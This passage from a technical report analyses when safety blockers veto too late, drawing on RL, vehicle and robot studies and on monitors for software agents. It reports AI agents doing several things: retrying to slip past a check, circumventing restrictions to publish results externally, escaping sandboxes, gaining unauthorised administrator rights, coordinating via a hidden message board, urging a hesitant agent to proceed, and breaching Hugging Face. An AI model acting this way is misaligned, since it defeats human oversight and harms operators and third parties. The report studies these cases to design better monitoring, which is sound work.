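An agent that lingers at the boundary, where one missed veto is fatal, is also a warning sign. Suppose the blocker misses one fatal proposal in 1,000. An agent that makes such a proposal once every 1,000 steps causes a catastrophe about once in a million steps, while an agent that sits at the boundary and makes one at every step causes a catastrophe about once in 1,000 steps. Rewards often draw agents to the boundary. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot barber that earns praise for a closer shave and so presses harder, at a steeper angle.

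### Intrinsic fear and the danger window

Lipton and colleagues wanted to stop agents from forgetting about catastrophes, as the Pong agent did when Saunders and colleagues relied on penalties alone. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, they disappear from its recent training data, and it drifts back towards them. The researchers added a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. Training works as follows:

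1. When a run ends in catastrophe, the program stores the last k states as "danger" and the earlier ones as "safe".
2. After every step, it trains the fear model on a batch that is half danger states and half safe ones.
3. It trains the agent as usual, but subtracts λ × F(s′) from the value of each action, where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

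The danger states stay in storage, so the fear model doesn't forget them. The fear model isn't a blocker, because it penalizes actions instead of vetoing them, but a blocker trained on the same labels depends on k in the same way.

The researchers first tried a game they had designed, in which a player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher she stands, but falls off the edge if she goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to turn back in time, but with more training it ended up always moving right. With k = 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

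They also began with a short window on Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. They found that in the bad runs the fear model's output was above zero only in the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5. They then adopted a window of k = 20. With this window, the agents far outperformed ordinary ones.

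They explain that a window that is too short marks only states from which the catastrophe is already inevitable. In the gas turbine example, the damage comes at step 11 and the turbine can't be saved from step 8 onward, so a window of three steps marks only lost states. A window of four also includes step 7, where cutting the fuel still works. A short window harms a blocker more than it harms the fear model, because a penalty on lost states can spread backwards through the agent's learning to the decision that led there, while a veto can't.

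This evidence is early and thin. Lipton and colleagues don't give the number of Cart-Pole runs that failed with the short window, and they didn't check whether a better controller could have saved the pole five moves before the end. They suspect that the intermediate values helped because they distinguish mild danger from certain disaster. These values probably arise because a state 15 steps before a fall also occurs in runs that end well, so it appears in the training data with both labels.

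On three Atari games, the researchers used k = 5 and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with a fear model scored higher than the ordinary agent on all three. They lost lives less often on Asteroids, but about as often on Seaquest.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, later tested danger models in worlds the agent had not seen. In a small grid world, lava kills the agent one step after the fatal action. A classifier trained on single actions vetoed those it judged fatal and moved on to the agent's next choice. It reduced deaths, but with more than 100 training worlds it also reduced the number of worlds the agent solved, possibly because of needless vetoes.

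In the platform game CoinRun, an agent may jump and land in lava a few steps later, with no way to save itself in mid-air. Averaging the decisions of several agents had reduced deaths in the grid world but made no significant difference in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between the jump and the death is the reason. They didn't try the classifier in CoinRun and note that such a classifier can't help when the fatal action comes many steps before the catastrophe.

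They then tested whether the agents' own estimates of future reward could predict a death. Predicting it one step ahead was much easier than ten steps ahead. This is a problem for training a blocker, because a fall into lava is easiest to predict when the blocker can no longer prevent it.

### Late on purpose

Some systems deliberately wait until a collision is unavoidable. Needless automatic braking or steering can hurt people, so designers often let a car override the driver only when a crash is almost inevitable. Many such systems check a few standard manoeuvres, such as hard braking and hard steering to either side, and intervene if none of them works. If the driver has an escape that isn't on the list, the override is a false alarm.

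Söntges and Althoff, in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, try to prove that a car has no escape left. They calculate every position and speed the car could reach over the next three seconds and remove those that would mean hitting something. Their simplifications only make this set larger. For example, the car in their model is more agile and takes up less space than a real one. So if the set is empty, a real car has no escape, but if it isn't empty, an escape may or may not exist.

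In Söntges and Althoff's simulated example, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while another approaches in the opposite lane. At first, the car may be able to overtake or brake. A little later, only braking may still work, and later still the set is empty. They conclude that the system should brake by the second moment to avoid the collision, or at the third to make it less severe.

The method has the advantage of raising few false alarms, though it may still raise some. It treats every place the other vehicles could reach as occupied, so an empty set means that no path is safe against everything they might do. Even then, a driver might have got through if the others had kept a steady speed.

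The drawback is that the blocker then reduces the harm instead of preventing it. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking 25 metres from an obstacle to avoid hitting it. If the model car can brake at 9 m/s², the proof comes only at about 22 metres, and the real car hits the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s. By then it has lost almost 90 per cent of its kinetic energy, so braking late still makes the crash much less severe.

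The result is worse if the driver could also swerve. Moving two metres sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds, in which the car travels 14 metres. A system that waits until swerving is impossible too would start braking 14 metres away and hit the obstacle at 13 m/s, with over 40 per cent of the car's original kinetic energy.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on the cost of a false alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, work out how many false alarms a monitor can afford before it does more harm than good. In simplified form, the highest acceptable share of good runs it may interrupt is

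p/(1 − p) × d × S/C,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, S the saving from each one it catches and C the cost of a false alarm. They applied this to simulated robot arms that tried to complete a task within 220 steps. An alarm stopped the attempt and started a new one. When 13.7 per cent of runs failed, even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step could afford to interrupt only about 3 per cent of the good runs. A real monitor, which raised the alarm when the robot stopped making progress, could afford 1 per cent and interrupted 7.

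Those failures only wasted time. If a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and would happen in one run in 1,000, the formula gives about 100 per cent, so a blocker that caught every catastrophe could interrupt every good run and still prevent as much harm as it caused. For the catastrophes in this report, waiting for proof is usually the wrong choice. Waiting makes sense in a car because the driver is normally competent and a slower crash does much less harm.

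### Replaying a failure backwards

To measure how late a blocker is, the builder has to find the point of no return in failed runs. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) did this in *PREFAIL* for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed and sometimes drops it. They replayed each failed run with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They kept halving the interval until they found the last moment when a stop worked. On the real robot, they had to physically repeat the run each time.

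They then trained a network to give a warning before that moment and used its output to control the robot's speed. In one run, the robot had dropped the object after 0.86 seconds. With the network, it slowed down as the risk rose and finished in 1.3 seconds, only 0.1 seconds longer than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the last useful moment as a false positive. This is a good rule, but readers have to check precision to see the effect of late alarms, because recall, the share of failures a monitor finds, still includes them. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 failures in time and the other 40 too late, and raises no other alarms, its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 60 per cent. On the real robot, their best network had a recall of 98.5 per cent and a precision of 94.4 per cent.

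Halving the interval assumes that if a rescue works at one moment, it would have worked at every earlier one. In a deterministic system, this holds if any rescue is allowed, because the agent could repeat the recorded actions and then carry out the later rescue. It may not hold for one fixed rescue, since an emergency stop might throw the object off during a sharp turn and work again a moment later. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues retested 20 failures with 32 attempts from every saved state, and in eight of those failures the success rate of a scripted rescue fell and then rose again during the run.

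A safer procedure works backwards one state at a time:

1. Save the complete state at every step, including the agent's memory and the blocker's decisions.
2. Restore some of these states, repeat the recorded actions and check that the same catastrophe follows.
3. From the last state before the catastrophe, let the strongest available planner try to reach a state known to be safe.
4. Do the same from each earlier state, and mark the last state that the planner saved. The estimated point of no return is the next step.
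5. Subtract the step of the first veto from the point of no return to get the lead time.
6. Repeat the rescues using only the substitute actions that the blocker itself can choose.

If the environment is deterministic, then once the planner has recovered from one state, all earlier states are recoverable too. Testing those earlier states is still a useful check on the planner, because any failure from one of them must be a planner error.

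In a system that moves in steps, the lead time must be at least one step, because the blocker has to veto the action that would lead to an unrecoverable state. A lead time of zero means the blocker first reacted when the state was already unrecoverable.

### An invented log

The following numbers are invented. A warehouse robot carries crates down a wet ramp with a closed door at the bottom and a level bay to one side. Hitting the door is the catastrophe. The robot makes a decision every half second, and when the blocker vetoes an action, it can only substitute braking. The robot has hit the door in five runs, and the builder has replayed each one. The fifth column shows the first step from which a calculation like that of Söntges and Althoff proves that no escape exists.

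| Run | Hits door at step | First veto | Last state saved | No escape, proven from | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 56 | 49 | 53 | −6 to −3 |
| B | 84 | 82 | 77 | 83 | −4 to +1 |
| C | 31 | 24 | 26 | 29 | +3 to +5 |
| D | 112 | none | 108 | 110 | no veto |
| E | 47 | 43 | 38 | 41 | −4 to −2 |

In run A, the point of no return lies between steps 50 and 53, so the first veto came between 1.5 and 3 seconds too late. The veto in run E was also late, and in run D the blocker missed the danger entirely.

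Run C failed differently. The first veto came at least 1.5 seconds before the point of no return, but the robot still hit the door. The blocker braked at every step from step 24 on, but the brakes couldn't hold the robot on the wet ramp, whereas the planner saved it by steering into the bay. If step 20 is the last state from which the builder can save the robot by braking alone, then the point of no return for a blocker that can only brake is step 21, and the veto came three steps late. Letting the blocker steer would have fixed this run without an earlier veto.

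The log also determines the necessary training window, which has to reach back to the last state that the planner saved. That state is 11 steps before the collision in run A, 7 in run B, 5 in run C, 4 in run D and 9 in run E. A five-step window would contain only lost states for runs A and E, and no states that the planner could save for run B.

### A failed rescue proves little

As with the hospital records, one successful rescue proves that a state was recoverable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it was lost. The estimated point of no return can therefore be too early but not too late, as long as the replay is accurate and chance plays no part. So a finding that a veto came in time, as in run C, is reliable, but a finding that a veto was late is only provisional. The proof of no escape is useful here too. In run B, the planner alone suggests that the veto was four steps late, but the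 proof leaves open the possibility that it came just in time.

*RESCUE* shows how much the choice of rescue matters. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of their simulated robots every 8 or 10 steps and restarted from these states over 128,000 times. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least 50 per cent. In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a recoverable state when the robot simply tried again, compared with 33 when it used a short scripted rescue in which it paused, let go of the object and drew back. For two deliberately weakened versions of the same robot, the script made things worse.

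The time limit matters too. A rescue had to finish within the steps remaining from the original 220. In a preliminary check on another group of 55 failures, giving the robot a fresh time limit changed the verdict on 29. A builder should therefore record the planner, the time limit and the success rate with every lead time.

Most alarms in these tests came after the last recoverable state, but this alone doesn't show that the monitors were badly timed. With one of the two robot controllers, an alarm at a random moment was also late in about 73 per cent of the recoverable failures, because rescue often became impossible early in the run. A blocker's lead times are more informative when compared with those of random vetoes on the same runs.

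If chance plays a part, each rescue needs several attempts, and the results may be unclear. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) describes a labelling rule for such cases. A model makes several attempts to continue from an error and several after undoing it. The state counts as recoverable if at least half the attempts to continue succeed. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of them succeed and at least half the attempts after undoing the error do. All other states are ambiguous. A success rate of one half is far too low for a blocker meant to prevent catastrophes to treat a state as recoverable, but the "ambiguous" label is worth copying.

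Replay can also fail to reproduce the earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, rebuilt earlier states by repeating the agent's recorded actions. Interface timing sometimes changed the result, so the researchers retried up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed. This is reasonable, but the excluded runs may be the ones in which timing mattered most.

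### Choosing a remedy

Lengthening the window is the easiest remedy because the builder only has to relabel an existing log. For the warehouse robot, the window would have to be at least 11 steps, plus any delay before a veto takes effect. But a longer window also marks more states from which the agent could easily have recovered. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent with a fear model can lose. If the best agent spends a fraction ε of its time in danger states and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. A longer window increases ε, and so raises this limit. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005, but with λ = 40, which they used for the hill game, it could be 0.4.

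The labels are attached to states, not actions, so a blocker that vetoes everything the agent proposes in a danger state also vetoes the actions that would get it out. The blocker should instead compare the states that the available actions lead to and allow the agent to move towards safety.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes a way to add lead time without a longer window. Its blocker uses a learned model to predict the agent's behaviour several steps ahead and applies a danger classifier to the predicted states. If the predicted risk is too high, a planner chooses the action instead. The warning comes earlier by the number of steps predicted, but the model's errors accumulate over those steps.

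A wider margin means vetoing at a lower estimated risk or a greater distance from the boundary. If the car at 20 m/s brakes at 35 metres instead of 25, the lead time is half a second. A wider margin helps with delays, noisy sensors and agents that linger at the boundary. It doesn't help if the risk estimate stays at zero until the state is lost, as in the failed Cart-Pole runs, because no threshold above zero would have produced an earlier warning. Too wide a margin can also hurt performance. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), agents with a low fear threshold never approached the frightening states and found the goal less often, while agents with a high threshold took more risks.

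A backup-plan check addresses lateness most directly, because it allows an action only if the system would still have a known way to recover afterwards. In run C, it would have simulated braking on the wet ramp and vetoed by step 20. A builder who can replay failures in a simulator already has much of what this check needs, but the simulator must also be fast enough to use while the system is running. If it is, the backup-plan check is the remedy to try first. A builder with only logs has to rely on a longer window. A margin can be added to either remedy.

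## Applying the method to AI agents that act through software

A language model can act on computers if a program runs the commands the model writes and returns the results as text. Such an agent can edit files, send messages and manage servers, sometimes for days at a time. Its blocker sits between the model and the program, and allows or blocks each command before it runs.

The definition of a recoverable state still applies, but the calculations mostly don't. The state now includes every file, permission and scheduled job on every machine the agent can reach, along with whatever other people have already read or copied, so nobody can list all the possible states. Nobody has an exact model either, because the effect of a command may depend on a stranger's server or on how someone reacts to an email. The harm can also come long after the agent's last command. For example, a scheduled job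 can delete a database hours after the session has ended, when the blocker has no proposals left to veto.

### A disk wipe that passes every check

Suppose a company asks an agent to retire an old server whose disk holds the only copy of its customer records. Copying the records to another machine takes 60 minutes. The wipe command queues a job that erases the disk 30 minutes later, and nobody can cancel the job once it is queued. The catastrophe set contains every state in which no complete copy of the records exists.

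Suppose that at 14:00 an agent queues a wipe of a disk that holds the only copy of some records, and a minute later it starts backing them up. The blocker checks whether each command destroys the last copy. It allows both, because the records are still on the disk after the wipe is queued and the backup only copies them. At 14:30 the storage system erases the disk when the backup is less than half finished. By then the agent may have reported success and ended its session. The log will contain no command that destroyed the last copy at the moment it ran.

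To catch the mistake, the blocker has to track how much longer the backup needs and how soon the wipe will happen. In steps of 15 minutes, this gives 20 states:

| Backup still needs | No wipe queued | Wipe in 30 min | Wipe in 15 min | Disk wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | recoverable | unrecoverable | unrecoverable | catastrophe |
| 45 min | recoverable | unrecoverable | unrecoverable | catastrophe |
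| 30 min | recoverable | recoverable | unrecoverable | catastrophe |
| 15 min | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | catastrophe |
| 0 min | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable |

The backward procedure produces this table in two rounds. The first removes the three states where the wipe is 15 minutes away and the backup needs at least 30 minutes. The second removes the two states where the wipe is 30 minutes away and the backup needs at least 45, because 15 minutes later the system will be in a state the first round removed. All the states with no wipe queued remain, since the agent can choose never to queue one.

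The agent's command at 14:00 would move the system from the top left cell to the one beside it, so a blocker with this table vetoes the command and tells the agent to start the backup first. The table allows the wipe command once the backup needs 30 minutes or less, but then even a slightly slow network would cause the records to be lost. A careful builder would wait for a finished and tested copy, which adds another half hour.

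Looking ahead a set number of commands would be a poor substitute for the table. If the agent issues a command every ten seconds, it issues 180 between queueing the wipe and losing the records, so a blocker that looks ten commands ahead would not detect the loss when the wipe is queued.

The table can be this small because only the two times matter, not the contents of the disk. When a system has too many states to list, the best general approach is for the builder to name a catastrophe, work out which few quantities decide whether someone can still avoid it, and track only those. The method protects only against dangers that someone has thought of, and it fails if the agent can queue a wipe through a tool the blocker doesn't watch.

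### Approval for listed actions

A simpler blocker keeps a list of commands that its builder considers irreversible and holds each one until a person approves it. The list would include the wipe command, and a person who checked for a backup would catch the mistake. But whether a command is irreversible depends on the state, since the same wipe is harmless once a copy exists. The list therefore produces many approval requests for harmless commands, and a person who gets dozens of them a day is likely to stop checking.

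Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026, *SafetyDrift*) tested a similar rule without a human reviewer. Their monitor flagged every use of a network tool, and any code that ran after the agent had read sensitive data. It flagged 17 of the 38 test runs in which the agent leaked data or broke another safety rule, and 19 of the 34 in which it didn't, so the monitor was no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. A person who looked at each flagged command might have done better.

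Persistent agents can also get past a check by trying again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a check blocked its first attempt, the model tried again in a way that the check didn't detect. OpenAI concludes that checks on single actions are not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Even a good check becomes more likely to fail at least once as an agent makes more attempts, because the small risks add up.

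An agent's refusal doesn't help if nothing enforces it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models refused a malicious request in words but later began inspecting files or changing the system anyway. The paper attributes this to the software around the model, which did not treat the refusal as final, so the model kept planning. For the same reason, a blocker should veto the goal as well as the command, for example by pausing the session after repeated attempts.

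### Making more states recoverable

A builder can move the point of no return instead of predicting it better. A snapshot is a saved state of a system that someone can restore later. Many storage systems make one in seconds because they record only what changes afterwards. A staged commit holds the agent's change so that anyone can cancel it before it takes effect.

In the disk-wipe example, all five unrecoverable states would become recoverable if the company could cancel the wipe until it began. The same would happen if copying took only 15 minutes, since the agent could then start the backup as late as 15 minutes after queueing the wipe. The snapshot has to be on another machine, because the wipe would erase a snapshot on the same disk. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time, so a 30-minute cancellation period is little use for a job that starts at night.

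Neither technique works outside the company's own systems. OpenAI describes an internal test in which its model found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model.

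This did little harm, but it shows that the point of no return for information is the moment it is published. Anyone at OpenAI could have stopped the model before it posted, but deleting the post afterwards made no difference. The system lacked a check that held every outgoing message until someone released it. The model also spent an hour trying to post, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to step in.

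### Monitors that judge sequences of actions

Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that records the most sensitive data an agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For instance, reading credentials raises the risk level, and irreversibly sending something over the network afterwards is a violation. The researchers ran a language model 357 times across 40 simulated office tasks and counted how often it moved from each level to every other. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of a violation within the next five steps, and intervenes if it is too high.

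On the test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and raised 13 false alarms.

However, the type of task may explain almost all of this success. In the full set of runs, the agent committed a violation in all 100 communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs and 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task before the agent had done anything would have caught 97 per cent of the violations, with false alarms on 12 per cent of the safe runs. The monitor, which also knows the type of task, caught 95 per cent, with false alarms on 12 per cent. The researchers note that their labels depend on the tool used, not the content, so they can't distinguish an email containing private data from one where the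 agent had removed it. This may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

They also use "point of no return" differently, to mean a state from which the agent commits a violation within five steps at least 85 per cent of the time. This definition depends on what the agent is likely to do rather than what it could still do, the same confusion that affected the log of turbine operators. An agent that has read private data but sent nothing can still stop, so its state is recoverable and a veto there comes in time. The monitor would probably make the opposite error with the disk wipe, because the estimated risk in system-administration tasks was below 5 per cent from every state. A blocker that relied on that estimate would be likely to let the wipe through.

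Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, whose method first appeared under the name Pro2Guard, use a similar model for household robots and self-driving cars. An expert writes a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The program then estimates from 30 recorded runs how the agent moves between combinations of these. The monitor steps in when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, either by ending the run or by warning the agent, which then plans again. The results for simulated household tasks were:

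| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Ends the run below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Ends the run below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Ends the run below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Ends the run below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes, but it also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent was a better tradeoff, since it prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and reduced the number of completed tasks by a fifth.

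In simulated driving, the monitor warned before every violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The 38.66-second warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. Only a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but at that threshold the warnings in three of the seven scenarios came less than a second before the violation. The car in the earlier braking example needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so a monitor that detects every violation may still give several warnings too late.

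Both monitors need an expert to choose the quantities. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small neural network to summarise the whole session in a memory of fixed size and predict how the next action will change it. The network gives one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the session. To train the second score, they label up to a fixed number of steps before a hazardous action, giving earlier steps lower values. This is a graded version of Lipton and colleagues' danger window, and it has the same weakness if the fatal mistake came before the window.

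Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe long runs and took 25 milliseconds per check. In a test with live agents, the safety rate was 72.9 per cent and agents kept 90.4 per cent of their usefulness. This was the best combination of any guardrail they tried, though more than a quarter of cases were still unsafe. The 96.3 per cent figure depends on which action is labelled hazardous. For the disk wipe, whoever labels the run would have to know that the dangerous step is queueing the job.

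OpenAI introduced a sequence monitor after pausing internal use of its long-running model. The monitor checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Pausing replaces the model's next action with no action, which is safer in software than in a car or a cart-pole because most files don't change when left alone. But pausing doesn't stop a job already in the queue.

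To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no figures. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a shared machine, but it timed out before taking effect. Because the timeout was luck, a company testing whether its blocker acts in time should grade a miss like this by what the command could have done.

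### Guardrails that predict consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of the earlier sections directly to language models. Its safe set is the viability kernel, except that the states are situations as the agent represents them. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained with the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues to recognise when an action would take the agent out of the safe set and to choose a substitute. ReGuard learns from what happens in a simulator, so nobody has to label text as dangerous.

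In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using text descriptions of the road. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs when it did all the steering, compared with 85 per cent for a guardrail with access to the simulator's exact state and 40 per cent for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

They then compared ReGuard with a monitor trained only on whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired this monitor with a strong recovery policy, which succeeded 82 per cent of the time when it drove the car from the start. The pair did not do substantially better than the agent alone, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the recovery policy to prevent the crash. This is the clearest evidence from language-model agents that a blocker needs to detect the point of no return as well as the catastrophe, even if it has a good recovery policy.

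The same experiment shows that a scoring rule can easily hide a veto that comes too late. The guardrail with the lowest failure rate simply refused to act when it detected danger. It scored well because the simulation ended before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a cart below a $50 budget while removing at most five items. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. The method also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues say that many kinds of software work don't have one.

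Another option is to ask a language model to predict what a command will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements. The agent worked without predictions, could ask for a prediction and then decide for itself, or had to revise any action that the predictor judged unsafe. These are the scores out of 100 on a benchmark of digital office work, where the safety score measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, data and information:

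| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice only | Safety, blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents, while advice lowered it for two. On a second benchmark, made up of simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20 to 33 per cent for one agent but lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (units of text that the models process) on the office tasks and three times as many on the household ones.

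The predictions got worse the further ahead they reached. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to judge the risk of actions up to six steps ahead in recorded runs. Several models missed many more risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy hardly changed because most actions were safe. Six steps is also a very short lookahead for a case like the disk wipe.

The researchers then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion by about 10 points. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but the agent scored only 13.7 on completion. Part of the benefit of blocking therefore seems to come from making the agent do less.

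They also replaced the predictions with actual results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions. One likely reason is that the copy shows only the immediate result. If the agent queued the disk wipe in the copy, the records would still be on the disk a moment later. To be useful, the copy would have to run for the 30 minutes until the wipe, followed by a check for a complete backup, like the backup-plan check in an earlier section.

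### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on cybersecurity evaluations in isolated virtual computers, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. From there they could reach a shared server to install software packages. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gives this sequence of events:

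| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the package server |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity brings the server down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
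| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, and agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

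OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by shutting down the evaluations before 11 July, so its own alert came eight days after the point of no return. The company could replace stolen credentials afterwards, but agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy.

The best opportunity to intervene was probably the decision to resume the evaluations after rebuilding the server. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, but it didn't change the agents' behaviour, and they had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered, although another team had noticed the activity in May. There should have been a rule against restarting evaluations until someone had explained how the agents got out and confirmed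 that they no longer could.

A monitor would also have had to follow the whole group of agents, because reading one agent's session at a time would have missed part of the danger. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

The agents also had no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Letting an agent report that it can't solve a task would give it a safe way to stop, much as a backup plan does for a vehicle.

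Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June, when stopping the agents would have been easiest, therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

### The date of AI takeover

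The same reasoning applies on a much larger scale. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people working to reduce the risk of AI taking control of the world should plan around the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly, rather than the day of the takeover. The point of no return could come years before the milestones forecasters usually discuss, such as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of world output within four years. If the takeover is fifteen years away but the point of no return is only five years away, a career plan that takes ten years to produce results would come too late.

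He describes three ways in which it could be too late before anything dramatic happens:

- A developer is about to deploy a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with ours. Nobody knows how to fix it, and others will soon be able to copy it.
- Less general AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, and economic and political pressure prevents a change of course.
- AI tools for persuasion divide people into hardened ideological camps that no longer take the problem seriously.

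One objection is that this point of no return is weaker than the one used in the rest of this report. A state is unrecoverable only if every course of action ends in catastrophe, whereas Kokotajlo asks when one group loses most of its influence. A government or company outside that group might still act after that. He also allows that the group's influence may fade over several years, which would make any single date somewhat arbitrary.

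A more serious difficulty is that nobody can test a claim that the point of no return has passed, because researchers can't replay history the way they can replay a robot's failure from an earlier state. As with the hospital records, believing it is too late can also make it true, because people stop trying. This is a good reason to use the argument to support acting earlier and never to justify giving up.

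After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated the model chiefly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, which is some evidence that developers can still change course. But OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Kokotajlo's scenario of imminent copying describes this situation, in which one company's restraint isn't enough.

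No blocker can calculate when a takeover will happen, but its builder can treat the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself. The catastrophe set would then include any state in which an agent runs where its operators can't stop it, can switch off its own monitoring, or holds access rights that nobody gave it. This lets the blocker respond to an earlier event that it can observe, as counting the fatal dose as the catastrophe does for the drug pump. In the Hugging Face case, on 26 June, 15 days before the break-in, agents held administrator rights that nobody had granted them.

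A safety blocker helps only in scenarios that involve an agent's commands. If companies gradually come to depend on AI systems, or persuasion tools harden political divisions, there may be no single action to block, and people would have to prevent the harm through laws and their own decisions.
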